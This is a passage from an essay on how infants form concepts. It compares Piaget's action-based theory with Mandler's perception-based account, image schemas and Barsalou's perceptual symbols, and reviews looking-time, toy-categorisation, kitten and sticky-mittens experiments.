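For Piaget, a baby has the psychological equivalent of the group when she can go back to a starting point or around an obstacle, even though she doesn't know these equations. The same structure applies to the movements of things. If the ball rolls from the armchair to the sofa and then to the door, the child should look by the door, even if she has only ever found it under the armchair. The structure also applies to her own body, which becomes one object among others. Piaget compares this change to the Copernican revolution, because the baby stops being the fixed centre of her world.

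Inverses also help to distinguish a thing that has moved from a thing that has changed. A teddy bear looks smaller when a baby crawls away from it, but she can undo that change by crawling back, whereas no movement of hers will undo the crumbling of a biscuit. Piaget argues that without reversible displacements, every movement would seem to her like crumbling, with one picture turning into another and nothing staying the same.

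It is less clear that babies have a group in their heads. A child who can see the armchair from the door can walk over to it without combining any displacements. Rutkowska, in *Reassessing Piaget's Theory of Sensorimotor Intelligence*, complains that Piaget dwells on the abstract structures that schemes come to form and neglects the mechanisms an infant would need to coordinate sensing with moving. This criticism seems right to me about the group, which precisely describes what a toddler can eventually do but doesn't explain how she does it.

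### From doing to thinking

A toddler who can find her way around a sofa does not yet have a concept of space. In the book's conclusion, Piaget says that if she could put her knowledge into words, it would amount to "one can do this with this object". She is trying to succeed, whereas someone thinking conceptually is trying to find out what is true, following rules that people share. Piaget argues that when she later has to imagine movements without making them, she repeats much of the same development in thought. He cites experiments by André Rey in which children between three and eight, given harder practical problems, met the obstacles of infancy again in the same order. Some expected a stick to pull an object along merely because the stick was lying next to it.

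The child eventually gains a set of operations, which are actions she can carry out in her head and reverse. For example, she can add two beads to three, or imagine doing so, and undo it by taking two away.

In *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) distinguishes two sides of thinking. The figurative side represents states at a single moment, and includes perception, imitation and mental images. The operative side covers how one state changes into another, and includes both physical actions and operations. He holds that the figurative side is always subordinate to the operative side, because people can understand a state only as the result of one transformation or the starting point of another.

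Sugar dissolving in water is a good illustration. The lump visibly shrinks and vanishes. Children under seven or eight told Piaget's team that the sugar no longer existed. Slightly older children thought it survived as invisible grains, but without weight or volume. At nine or ten they added that the grains kept their weight, and at eleven or twelve that they kept their volume, so the water would not sink back to its old level once the sugar dissolved. All the children could see the same glass, but the older ones could also divide the lump into parts in their heads and put the parts together again. Piaget thinks this is how they knew that nothing had been lost. The shrinking lump suggests the idea of tiny grains, as Piaget admits, but nobody can see that the invisible grains add up to the original lump.

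Piaget also argues more generally that knowledge is not a copy of reality. To make a copy, he says, we would have to know the original, but if knowledge is a copy, we can know the original only by copying it. So we could never tell whether the copy was accurate. This argument is weaker than the sugar experiment. A camera copies a scene without knowing anything about it, so copying does not require knowledge of the original. Checking the copy is a real difficulty, but acting does not remove it, since a child learns whether an action worked by seeing or feeling the result.

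### Ten pebbles

Piaget also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction by where the knowledge comes from. A child who lifts various objects learns that big things usually weigh more than small ones. Piaget calls this simple abstraction, because the knowledge comes from the objects. In reflective abstraction, it comes from the child's own coordination of actions.

Piaget's example is a story that a mathematician told him about the mathematician's own childhood. The boy put some pebbles in a row, counted them from left to right and got ten. He counted from right to left and was astonished to get ten again. Then he arranged them in a circle and counted in both directions, with the same result. He had discovered that a sum does not depend on the order of counting.

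Piaget thought this knowledge came from the boy's actions. The pebbles had a weight and a colour, but they had no order until he arranged them and no total until he put them together. He therefore learned something about arranging and counting that he could also have learned with buttons.

A simple proof supports this reading. The boy counts by giving each pebble one number word and using each word once. If he swaps the pebbles that get "three" and "seven", this is still true, so he still ends at "ten". Enough swaps can produce any order, so every order must give ten. He had tried four of the 3,628,800 possible orders, which would be weak evidence about the rest, but the proof covers them all and refers only to what he does with words and pebbles.

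However, it also assumes that the pebbles stay separate. Piaget concedes that the boy couldn't have done the same with drops of water, which run together. A critic could say that the boy had learned from long observation that pebbles don't merge, and that his discovery depended on this as much as on his counting. The boy's astonishment is also awkward for Piaget, since it suggests that the boy needed to see the results. Piaget later called cases of this kind "pseudo-empirical" abstraction. Von Glasersfeld explains that this happens when a child reads a result off an abacus, although the child's own activity put the result there.

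Piaget thinks logic also grows out of action. He lists four ways of coordinating actions: joining them, putting them in order, matching one with another, and finding where they overlap. Each has a counterpart in logic or mathematics. Babies join and order actions before they can speak, as when they use one action as the means to another. He therefore rejects the view that logic is only a set of linguistic conventions, though he does not deny that language matters to it.

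The pebble example fits "ten" much better than "apple". Von Glasersfeld describes a child who has only seen red apples and then sees a relative's basket of yellow ones. The child has to replace "red" in the concept with something like a blank that various colours can fill. Von Glasersfeld says such concepts are formed by abstraction from experience, as the philosopher John Locke described, and not by reflective abstraction. Piaget would answer that a child can take in features of apples only through forms of organisation that she has built by acting. Even if that is true, action plays a less direct role in everyday concepts than in number.

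### What a concept would have to be

For Piaget, knowing an object means "constructing systems of transformations that can be carried out on or with this object". To have the concept of a cup, a child would need to grasp that she can fill and empty it, tip it over and set it upright, or turn it round until the handle appears. Babies lack some of this understanding at first. Piaget describes one who could not turn his bottle the right way round because he did not know it had another side.

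So a copy of how cups look, however detailed, would not be a concept of a cup. Photographs of a cup from a thousand angles would each show a state, but not how to get from that state to another. Adding a rule for which view follows from which turn would supply some of the missing operative knowledge without changing the photographs.

Piaget's interpreters disagree about how such a system relates to the world. Piaget writes that the system is more or less isomorphic to transformations in reality, meaning that it has roughly the same structure as they do. Rutkowska takes this as a sign that he still thought of knowledge as a model of an objective world. Von Glasersfeld thinks that, for Piaget, knowledge only has to fit the world well enough for the creature to get by. On that reading, creatures with different bodies could have different concepts that worked equally well.

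Piaget's theory leaves open how much counts as action. His operations are actions that nobody can see, and von Glasersfeld suggests that even in perception a shift of attention can often take the place of a physical movement. This makes the theory more plausible for a child who sits still and thinks, but harder to test. If the boy with the pebbles had learned the same thing by watching his sister count them, Piaget could still say that he had acted, by counting along in his head.

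Piaget therefore claims both that concepts come from physical actions and that they consist of actions that have become internal and reversible. A short computer program that adds displacements would obey all four of his equations without ever having moved, so it would have the structure he describes but not the history of physical action. Piaget studied children, who have both, so we cannot learn from his observations whether the structure alone would be enough for having concepts.

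## How could concepts come from perception instead?

A baby too young to pick up a cup can still watch other people use one. Several times a day she sees milk go in, the cup tip and the milk come out. Piaget thought this watching played a minor role, because he saw perception as subordinate to actions and operations. Jean Mandler, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks babies get their first concepts mainly from watching.

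In *How to Build a Baby*, Mandler (1992) argues that Piaget did not adequately explain how schemes become concepts. In his theory, babies imitate more and more complicated actions until they can do so inwardly, as mental images, and these images make thought possible. She asks how forming an image of a thing would give anyone a concept of it, since a mental picture of a cup might contain no more than the sight of the cup did. She also objects to his timing, because babies can recall absent things, and some can use a few signs of a sign language, before they are skilled at handling objects. She infers that much of their early conceptual knowledge comes from observation. She thinks babies can imitate an action because they already have some concept of what they are copying, which reverses Piaget's order.

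### Containment and path

In two 1987 books, the philosopher Mark Johnson and the linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "image schema" for a simple spatial or bodily pattern that many different experiences share. Tea in a cup, a coin in a purse and a person in a room all involve an inside, a boundary and an outside, which together make up the schema CONTAINMENT. A rolling ball and a cat crossing a kitchen share the schema PATH, which leaves out what is moving, its speed and the shape of its route.

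An image schema is less detailed than a mental image, so CONTAINMENT has no handle or colour. Its parts are related like the parts of a layout, not like those of a sentence or definition. Lakoff thought people could draw conclusions from such a layout. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, then the coin is in the bag. Mandler explains that Lakoff suggested people understand reasoning about classes through the same pattern. For example, if all cups are containers and this is a cup, then this is a container. He also traced the logical relation "P or not P" to the fact that a thing is either in a container or not in it. But a spoon in a cup usually sticks out of it, so the spatial pattern has to be simplified before it yields a strict logical rule.

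Johnson defined image schemas as recurring patterns in people's perceptual interactions and motor programs, so in his account a learner's own movements are one of their sources. Gibbs and Colston (1995), in *Reality of Image Schema*, illustrate this with Johnson's example of balance, which we learn "with our bodies". A baby stands, wobbles and drops to the floor, then tries again until she can stay up. Gibbs and Colston describe image schemas as visual, auditory, kinaesthetic (felt through movement) and tactile all at once. "Perception-based" therefore describes Mandler's account much better than Johnson's.

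In *On defining image schemas*, Mandler and Pagán Cánovas (2014) object that Johnson and Lakoff treated perceiving, acting and internal feelings as contributing to concepts in the same way. They add that a pattern can't be a spatial abstraction and also exist in every sense. This second objection is weak, because a person can find the same shape by seeing a square or by feeling one. Mandler herself wrote in 1992 that a baby could get the pattern for "moves by itself" either by watching things or by feeling her own body move, with the same result. Her real disagreement with Johnson is over whether the baby has to feel anything, and whether the feeling becomes part of the pattern.

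### From a moving cat to "animal"

Mandler distinguishes having a concept of something from being able to recognise it. Six-month-old babies can tell male faces from female ones, although even adults can't say how they do it. In *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts* (Mandler, 2008), she recalls believing that people's eyes were higher than their ears until she looked around during a seminar. She had seen thousands of faces and would have been startled by one that looked like that. So her perceptual system had the right information, but her concept of a face did not include it.

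To get from one to the other, she proposes an innate mechanism that she first called perceptual analysis and later Perceptual Meaning Analysis. Suppose a baby sees a cat get up from a rug, cross the kitchen and turn towards someone who calls it.

1. The cat's movement attracts her attention. She takes in a great deal of other information without noticing it, but the mechanism works only on what she attends to.
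2. The mechanism redescribes what she is attending to in a small vocabulary of spatial primitives. The cat becomes a THING and its route a PATH. The path starts without CONTACT, because nothing pushed the cat. Its response to the caller becomes a LINK, Mandler's term for one thing's movement depending on another's. The fur and the number of legs drop out.
3. The baby meets the same cluster of primitives when she watches people, dogs and birds. She associates the primitives with each other and so forms a first concept of an animal, as a thing that starts itself and interacts with other things from a distance.
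4. She can later use this concept to form a conscious image, or attach a word to it. The image schemas themselves never become conscious.

The first concept of an inanimate thing uses many of the same primitives, but in a different combination.

| What the baby watches | How it starts moving | Does it respond from a distance? | Resulting concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Without contact | Yes | Animal |
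| Ball | When something hits it | No | Inanimate thing |
| Wind-up toy with a delay | Apparently without contact | No | Unclear |

The wind-up toy is Mandler's own example of a thing that could fool a baby. In 1992 she thought the shape of its path would help babies tell it from an animal, since animals tend to move irregularly and mechanical things in straight lines. She had noticed young children making toy fish and turtles hop along a table. By 2008 she had dropped this primitive, because even adults find it hard to say what makes movement look animate. She instead treated the shape of a path as perceptual information that babies associate with the concept.

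A baby's first concept of an animal may include things that aren't animals. Babies smile and coo at a mobile that turns whenever they press their heads on a pillow, and Mandler suggests that they take it to be animate. This example fits poorly with a theory that concepts come from watching, because the mobile responds to the baby's own movements. Mandler answers that even newborns can learn connections between two events in their surroundings, so a baby could in principle find the same pattern without taking part.

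Her theory also predicts that broad concepts come before narrow ones. When a baby sees someone put an apple into a bowl, the mechanism's output is roughly THING INTO CONTAINER. A cup is at first just another container to the baby, even though she can see that it looks different from a pan. Later she adds the cup's shape and name.

Mandler has revised the vocabulary several times. In *The spatial foundations of the conceptual system* (Mandler, 2010), she estimates that about 25 primitives would be enough for the first year of life. A tentative list in *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment* (Mandler, 2012) has 16 entries, two of which record whether a baby can see a thing, which Mandler admits is not spatial information. Nobody can observe the primitives directly, so she infers them from what young babies attend to. It is also hard to show that babies have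 concepts in her sense, meaning knowledge they could consciously bring to mind. Shutts and Spelke (2004), in *Straddling the Perception Concept Boundary*, point out that babies can't put their beliefs into words, so experimenters have to infer such knowledge from babies' behavior.

### How spatial patterns could lead to abstract concepts

Spatial concepts such as paths and containers seem a poor basis for thinking about time or ownership. Mandler answers that people extend these concepts by analogy, and that language and bodily feelings supply some of what is missing.

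Mandler's account of force shows how a feeling can become part of a concept. A baby first sees one ball hit another and interprets this as motion passing from one thing into the next. She also sees moving things stop at obstacles, which gives her BLOCKED PATH. In the second half of her first year, she pushes against something that won't move and feels what Mandler calls an "umph". She associates the feeling with the spatial pattern, so that either can call up the other, and eventually learns the word "force" for the combination. Mandler thinks the child has analysed only the spatial part, and that the feeling stays vague.

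Mandler gives a similar account of time. People feel time passing, but they think of it as a line or a path, as in "a long time" or "going back in time". The concept of possession may begin as the end of a path. Mandler watched a two-year-old say "my book" and "my watch" regardless of who owned them, and took this as a request for the thing to move to the child. Children form concepts of mental states later and with more difficulty. Babies can associate the feeling of trying with a path towards a goal, but Mandler finds no obvious spatial pattern for knowing something, and suspects that children need language to form that concept.

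Mandler and Pagán Cánovas think that adult metaphors keep traces of these early patterns. Babies attend to things going in and out of containers before they understand that a tall object won't disappear into a short one. They note that adults readily speak of a country being in someone's heart, regardless of its size, but almost never use metaphors in which it makes no difference whether a thing is inside or outside. Their examples are suggestive, but they had not yet counted how often each kind of metaphor occurs.

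The example of time also shows that the spatial pattern leaves something out. A child can walk back along a path but can't go back to yesterday. If her concept of time were only a path, she should expect to be able to return, so she must also know something that rules this out. Mandler attributes the difference to the experience of living through time, which she considers nonconceptual. But people can think and explain that yesterday won't come back, so this knowledge seems to be part of their concept of time.

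### Thinking as partly perceiving again

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou also derives concepts from perception, but in his theory they keep much more of the original experience. In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), he argues against theories in which people think in symbols that have nothing in common with seeing, hearing or touching.

When someone drinks tea from a cup, the parts of her brain that handle sight, touch and movement are active. She attends to some parts of the experience, such as the cup's shape, its warmth or the effort of lifting it, and her brain stores a record of each. Barsalou calls these records perceptual symbols. When she later thinks about a cup, her brain partly reactivates the areas that were active when she perceived one. She may not notice any image, and the re-enactment can be inaccurate.

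As she comes across more cups, the stored records build up into a simulator, which can produce a different simulation for each occasion. She may re-enact the heat of a mug when she wants to warm her hands, or reaching for a high shelf when she is tidying up. For Barsalou, having a concept of a cup is having a simulator for cups. He extends this to abstract concepts by including events inside the mind. For example, a person who hears that there is a cup on the shelf can simulate the scene, look at the shelf and notice that what they see matches the simulation. Barsalou thinks that repeated experiences of this kind give people their basic sense of "true".

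Barsalou includes the warmth of a cup in the concept, while Mandler would count it as an addition to a spatial core. But their theories are partly compatible. Mandler wrote in 2008 that whether her mechanism produces image schemas or perceptual symbols matters little for explaining where concepts come from. In 2012 she suggested that image schemas could supply the vocabulary for simulations.

Mandler objects to the idea that simulations are always specific to a context. When a 14-month-old sees someone give a toy dog a drink from a cup, he may imitate this with a toy cat. Mandler concludes that any simulation he runs must involve a container moving to an animal, not a cup moving to a dog. This doesn't quite follow, because he might re-enact the dog in detail and still treat the cat as close enough. And since Barsalou's perceptual symbols record only the components a person attends to, a baby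 who attends to little will also have simulations with little detail.

Mandler also rejects the claim, which she attributes to other researchers, that people must simulate an action in their own motor system to recognise it. Patients with apraxia, who no longer know how to use objects correctly, can still recognise the objects and can tell when others use them correctly. This is good evidence against the claim, but weaker evidence about how concepts begin, because most of these patients could use the objects before they fell ill.

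### Does a pattern mean anything by itself?

Mandler presented image schemas as a way round the symbol grounding problem. She wrote that an image schema, unlike an arbitrary mark, needs no other symbol or system to interpret it, because its "meaning resides in its own structure". Ulrich Müller and Willis Overton, developmental psychologists who defend an approach close to Piaget's, object in *How to Grow a Baby* (1998) that a pattern extracted from perception has no meaning until an agent uses it.

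A dot in a circle, for example, could stand for a pea in a bowl, a ship in a harbour or the yolk of a fried egg, and nothing in the figure shows which. The figure doesn't even determine which side of the line is the inside, since either half of a globe could be the inside of a circle drawn around its equator. A person who uses the figure to keep track of a pea knows that the inside is where the pea stays when the bowl moves.

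The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis raised a related objection. They thought Mandler's theory relied on concepts resembling what they represent. She replied in *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts* that they had mistaken her diagrams for the image schemas themselves. She also holds that the parts of a schema give each other meaning, since nothing can have an inside without an outside. That explains how the parts differ from each other, but not how any of them comes to be about bowls, and relations among words leave the same thing unexplained.

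A better reply starts from Mandler's view that babies use image schemas to recall past events, solve simple problems and make inferences about things they can't see. If a baby uses CONTAINMENT to work out where the pea has gone, the pattern has a use, and it came from watching real bowls. But this reply concedes to Müller and Overton that structure alone is not enough. They and Mandler would disagree mainly about what counts as use. Mandler accepts an inference that a baby makes while sitting still, whereas a follower of Piaget would want to trace it back to physical actions. Either way, the dispute is about reference, and two learners' concepts of a container could still have the same structure.

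### What happened to the body?

Others accept image schemas but think Mandler has removed too much from them. *Images Schemas in Conceptual Development* (2008), a reply to her article of the same year, argues that her theory leaves concepts "stripped of their embodied roots". It proposes instead that bodily experience matters throughout life and that image schemas stay connected to what a person is perceiving and doing. People may create many broad or abstract concepts on the spot to suit a task, so there may be no fixed spatial pattern underlying them.

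Mandler replied two years later by restricting the term "image schema" to spatial information. She accepts that feelings of force and balance enrich concepts, but calls them secondary because they have much less structure. A person can describe in some detail how a tightrope walker leans one way and then the other, but can say little about the feeling of balance. Spatial patterns therefore seem more useful for recalling events and drawing inferences. She also points out that babies lack the hand control to act effectively on objects for their first five or six months, and concludes that their own actions don't inform their concepts then.

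Mandler's point about structure is plausible, though it may partly reflect what is easy to put into words. People who can't describe how they balance on a bicycle can still detect and correct small changes in balance. Her point about hands is less convincing. Babies suck, turn their heads and follow things with their eyes long before they can grasp, and Piaget's observations began with such actions. Mandler knows that some of Piaget's defenders count eye movements as action, but replies that Piaget himself traced concepts to physical interaction with objects. Even if she is right about the first six months, adults' concepts could still depend on later bodily experience.

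Allen and Bickhard (2013), in *Stepping off the pendulum*, make a more general criticism of any theory that assumes new representations are built out of old ones. They call this assumption foundationalism. Nativists suppose that babies are born with a rich stock of representations, while empiricists suppose that they start with a sparse one, supplied by perception. Allen and Bickhard argue that neither side explains how representations could exist in the first place.

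The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used a similar difficulty to argue that people can't learn basic concepts at all. If learning "cup" means testing the hypothesis that something is a cup, the learner must already have the concept. Mandler answers that babies don't learn their first concepts by testing hypotheses, because an innate mechanism redescribes what they see. This answers Fodor's argument, but Allen and Bickhard can still ask why THING and PATH represent anything. Saying that evolution supplied them leaves that question unanswered, since evolution must then have produced representations from something that wasn't a representation. If evolution can do that, a developing baby might be able to as well.

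Their own proposal, which they compare to Piaget's, is that representations emerge as a child builds up ways of acting. Anticipation is central to it. A baby who tilts a cup towards her mouth anticipates milk. If the cup is empty, her anticipation is wrong, and she can find this out without anyone correcting her. So she can already be right or wrong about the world, even if she had no earlier representation of milk to build on. *Emergence Unleashed* (2025) applies the same argument to how young children come to understand other people, and again concludes that only an action-based approach is adequate.

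The argument is weakest in claiming that only action can make a state a representation. A baby who watches her brother tilt a cup can also anticipate milk and be wrong. If anticipation that can fail makes a state a representation, then watching seems to produce representations too, unless all anticipation counts as action. Acting gives the baby more control, because she can tilt the cup again and see whether the same thing happens. That is a good reason to think acting helps her learn, but it doesn't show that she couldn't learn without it.

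### What must a learner have done to understand "in"?

The four theories have different implications for a learner who has watched people fill and empty containers for years but has never handled one. Neither Piaget nor the others addressed exactly this case, so the last column shows what their theories suggest.

| Theory | What a learner needs in order to understand containment | A learner who has only watched |
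|---|---|---|
| Piaget | To put things in and take them out, and later to do and undo this in thought | Would recognise containers but probably lack the concept |
| Johnson | To experience containment through the body as well as by sight, as when eating or going in and out of rooms | Would have part of the pattern |
| Mandler | To attend to things going into and out of containers | Would have the concept |
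| Barsalou | To perceive many cases, through any of the senses or through movement, and store parts of them | Would have a concept without the feel of handling a container |

Johnson treats the body as a container that everyone knows from the inside. Mandler, by contrast, expects babies to find it easier to analyse milk going into a cup, which they can see, than milk going into their own mouths.

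Tight containment is a harder case for Mandler. Korean children learn, among their first words, a verb for fitting things tightly together, as when someone puts a cassette in its case. Mandler suggests building this concept from CONTAINER and BLOCKED PATH, because a tightly fitting object can't move about. Babies can apparently learn to tell tight from loose containment by sight at around five months. But a lid that fits tightly can look much like one that just rests in place, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to pull. On Barsalou's theory, someone who had never pulled a lid could still have a concept of tightness and use it to predict which lids will fall off, but would have no memory of the resistance to re-enact.

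## Do infants' first concepts depend on what they can do?

A four-month-old can watch a box disappear behind a screen but can't yet fetch it. According to Piaget, she doesn't know the box is still there, because that knowledge comes from coordinating actions, which she hasn't yet done. According to Mandler, she could have learned it by watching. Babies of this age can't search for things or answer questions, so experimenters mostly measure how long they look.

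### A screen that turns through a box

The best-known test uses a screen that moves like a drawbridge. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) let babies watch the screen rise from the floor, tip over until it lay flat on the far side, and come back. They repeated this until the babies lost interest (habituation), then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the impossible event, the screen went all the way over, as if the box had gone, then came back to reveal the box where it had been. Babies looked longer at the impossible event. The researchers concluded that the babies knew the hidden box still existed and that the screen couldn't pass through it.

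Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger babies. While the screen hid the box, an assistant lowered it out of the way. To check whether babies simply prefer a bigger movement, other babies watched the screen make the same two movements with no box. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

| Babies | Number | Behind the screen | Full turn | Partial turn |
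|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | 12 | Box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months | 12 | Nothing | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| Nearly 4 months, habituated quickly | 9 | Box | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Nearly 4 months, habituated slowly | 11 | Box | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| Nearly 4 months, habituated quickly | 7 | Nothing | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3½ months, habituated quickly | 12 | Mr Potato Head toy | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, habituated slowly | 12 | Mr Potato Head toy | 23.2 | 26.4 |

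The 4½-month-olds looked much longer at the full turn, but only if there was a box in the way. The younger babies as a whole showed no reliable difference, though those who had lost interest within six or seven showings did. Baillargeon noticed this split in the data from the first group of younger babies, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the same split gave the same result in the next group. She suggests that the babies who took longer to lose interest may have been tired or bored, or may not yet have formed firm expectations about objects.

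Piaget held that infants begin to believe that objects continue to exist when hidden at about nine months. Baillargeon disagrees, concluding that no explanation of this belief can rely on motor skills that develop after the third month. She allows that action could still play a part, since babies under four months stretch their arms towards things and might notice that their hands sometimes hide objects and sometimes disappear behind them.

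### Surprise or familiarity?

The impossible event also had the familiar movement, since the babies had already watched the screen turn all the way over many times. Babies often prefer something new, but they can prefer something familiar if they haven't finished taking it in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argue in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* that a preference for the familiar could explain the original result even if the babies knew nothing about the hidden box.

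Their argument is easiest to follow in symbols. Let L be how long a baby generally looks, S the effect of a change in how far the screen turns, B the effect of adding or removing the box, and P the effect of seeing something impossible. The model adds each effect when it applies and subtracts it when it doesn't. For a baby habituated to the full turn without a box, it gives:

- Impossible event: L − S + B + P
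- Possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference is 2P − 2S. So a baby will look longer at the impossible event if impossibility surprises her (P is positive) or if she merely prefers the familiar turn (S is negative).

To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 babies aged about 5½ months to a full turn with no box, a partial turn that stopped at a box, or the impossible full turn with a box in the way. They then showed every baby all three events, along with a partial turn with no box. Babies looked longest when the movement had changed and a box had been added or removed. Once the model accounted for these changes, whether the event was possible explained almost none of the remaining variation in looking time. Babies who had first seen the full turn with no box looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7. This was the reverse of the 1985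 result, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 52 babies, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement than those who had seen it seven times.

However, applying the same model to Baillargeon's 4½-month-olds supports her interpretation. With no box, both events are possible and the difference between them is just −2S. Her babies without a box looked 1.1 seconds less at the full turn, whereas those with a box looked 11.5 seconds more. Familiarity should have had the same effect in both groups, which leaves a difference of 12.6 seconds to be explained by impossibility. This calculation assumes that the two groups had similar preferences, and with only 12 babies in each, they may not have. These experiments alone therefore can't easily resolve the conflict between the laboratories, and the screen experiment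 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

A later experiment required more than a preference between two movements. In *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties*, Baillargeon found that seven-month-olds considered a hidden object's height, and whether it could be squashed, in judging where the screen should stop. Seven months is still earlier than Piaget's date, but most infants that age can already grasp things, so this result is less informative about whether such reasoning depends on grasping.

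### Why looking and searching disagree

A baby who looks longer at the impossible event may still not try to lift a cloth off a toy. Baillargeon attributes this to the two-step action that searching requires, but concedes that the babies Piaget watched could already pull a chain to shake a toy at three or four months, which also involves acting on one thing to affect another. Bogartz and colleagues cite later work suggesting that difficulty with such sequences probably doesn't fully explain why babies fail to search.

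The two tests also require different kinds of knowledge. In the looking test, the baby watches an event and only has to notice that something doesn't fit. In the search test, nothing happens until she acts, so she has to remember the toy, have some idea where it is and use that idea to guide her hands. A faint memory of the toy might be enough for the looking test but too weak to guide a search. The psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore suggested that looking-time experiments may show that babies represent a past event without showing that they believe the object has existed all along.

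So a baby might pass the looking test but lack some of what Piaget meant by an object concept, such as treating a ball's position as independent of her own actions. Mandler is cautious about looking times for another reason. She thinks they reveal perceptual knowledge, which a baby could have without any concept. Shutts and Spelke reply that this is sometimes true, but that how long babies look at an ordinary event can depend on something they saw more than a minute earlier. Perception of the present scene can't easily explain that. Looking time can have several causes, so experimenters need control conditions to identify which one is responsible.

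### Animals and vehicles

Mandler preferred to watch what babies do with toys. Shutts and Spelke describe several tasks she used with Laraine McDonough. In one, young children get a mixture of toy animals and vehicles, and the experimenter records the order in which they touch them. Under some conditions, the children touch all the animals one after another. In another task, babies examine a series of toys from one category, such as animals, and then a toy from the other category. By seven months, they examine that last toy more closely when the categories are animals and vehicles, but they don't do this when the categories are dogs and cats until near the end of their first year.

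Babies seem to sort toys by broad kind rather than by overall appearance. They group bears with seagulls but separate seagulls from aeroplanes, even though a toy seagull looks more like a toy aeroplane than like a toy bear. They also have more trouble separating dogs from cats, apparently because both are animals. These results fit Mandler's prediction that broad concepts come before narrow ones. Slightly older babies also treat toy animals and vehicles differently. After seeing an experimenter give a toy dog a drink, they will give one to a bird but not to an aeroplane, and they are as likely to give one to a cat as to another dog.

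In experiments with pictures, by contrast, three-month-olds tell cats from dogs more readily than they tell animals from furniture. Mandler answers that pictures test perception while the toy tasks test concepts, but Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas have argued that one system based on perception explains both sets of results. Shutts and Spelke add that a baby might see the drinking dog as a "thing with eyes and varied texture getting a drink", which would also lead her to choose the cat or the bird over the aeroplane.

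They suggest testing this with objects whose appearance doesn't reveal what kind of thing they are. In an experiment by Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey, 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a faceless object if it had earlier responded to a person, but not if it had moved and beeped without responding. The object looked the same in both cases, so the babies must have relied on its behavior. If babies also gave drinks only to faceless objects that had behaved like animals, surface features could not explain their choice.

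Even then, the result would not show that babies can form concepts without acting, since seven-month-olds have had some practice handling things. It counts against the idea that the feel of handling produces the distinction, because a plastic gull and a plastic aeroplane must feel rather similar. But babies also pat dogs and ride in cars. Nelson, in *A welcome turn to meaning in infant development*, accepts much of Mandler's theory but wants more emphasis on babies' active participation in events like these. The toy tasks can't separate the effects of participating from those of watching.

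### Kittens on a trolley

Richard Held and Alan Hein separated the effects of moving and seeing in a 1963 experiment with kittens. They raised the kittens in darkness before putting them in an apparatus in pairs, as Hoffmann and Patni describe in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025). One kitten walked around, pulling a trolley that carried the other. Both saw similar things, but only the first controlled what it saw by walking. Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens stretched out their paws towards a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at an approaching object. Only the kittens that had walked around passed these tests.

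This is strong evidence that seeing is not enough for learning to guide movement by sight, but much weaker evidence about concepts, because none of the three tests measured whether a kitten treats different things as one kind. A passive kitten might have been able to tell a drop from a floor without knowing how to respond. It had also spent its time in the light being moved about by another animal, and may have learned that what it saw had little to do with its own efforts. A human baby who only watches is less passive than that, because she can at least turn her head towards what interests her.

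### Three minutes in sticky mittens

In the closest experiment with human babies, Amy Needham and her colleagues put Velcro-covered mittens on three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp, and gave them toys that stuck to the mittens. The babies could then pick up a toy by swatting it.

In 2005, Jessica Sommerville and her colleagues used the mittens to study whether acting changes how babies understand other people. Their test came from a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward. A baby sees two toys, say a bear on the left and a ball on the right, and watches someone reach repeatedly for the bear. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches either for the bear in its new place or for the ball in the bear's old place. Woodward's six- and nine-month-olds looked longer at the reach for the ball, which suggests they had understood the earlier reaches as aimed at the bear. Three-month-olds normally look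 equally long at both reaches. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) recount in *The sticky mittens paradigm* that three-month-olds who spent 200 seconds in sticky mittens before the test responded as the older babies had, while those who wore the mittens only afterward did not.

Sarah Gerson and Woodward later compared babies who wore the mittens with babies who watched for a matched amount of time. In two studies of three-month-olds, only the babies who had acted came to see the reaches as directed at a particular toy. Acting may have taught them this by giving them a goal of their own, which they could then recognise in someone else. But a baby who has just swatted a toy is also likely to be looking at it when it moves, and may simply have paid better attention to the contact between hand and toy.

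Van den Berg and Gredebäck found good support, from six independent samples, for the effect on understanding other people. Evidence that the mittens improve babies' own reaching was much weaker. In *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, 24 babies who were not yet reaching practised over 16 days, and only those in ordinary mittens ended up significantly ahead of 13 untrained babies in touching toys they were looking at. Needham (2021), in *Learning from sticky mittens*, disputed parts of the review and offered new data. In *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) followed a plan fixed in advance and assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of daily mittens, two weeks of watching or no training. The mittens did not make the babies more successful at reaching.

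If sticky mittens don't reliably teach babies to reach, then better reaching probably doesn't explain why babies come to see other people differently. The effect of training is also narrow. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, point out that trained babies see a person's reach as directed at a toy only if the person wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. Yet trained babies look longer when someone takes a needless detour to reach a toy, although their training didn't involve detours. Liu and colleagues infer that the babies already knew something about reaching, and that the mittens helped them apply it by making picking up a toy as simple as touching it.

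### Three-month-olds without mittens

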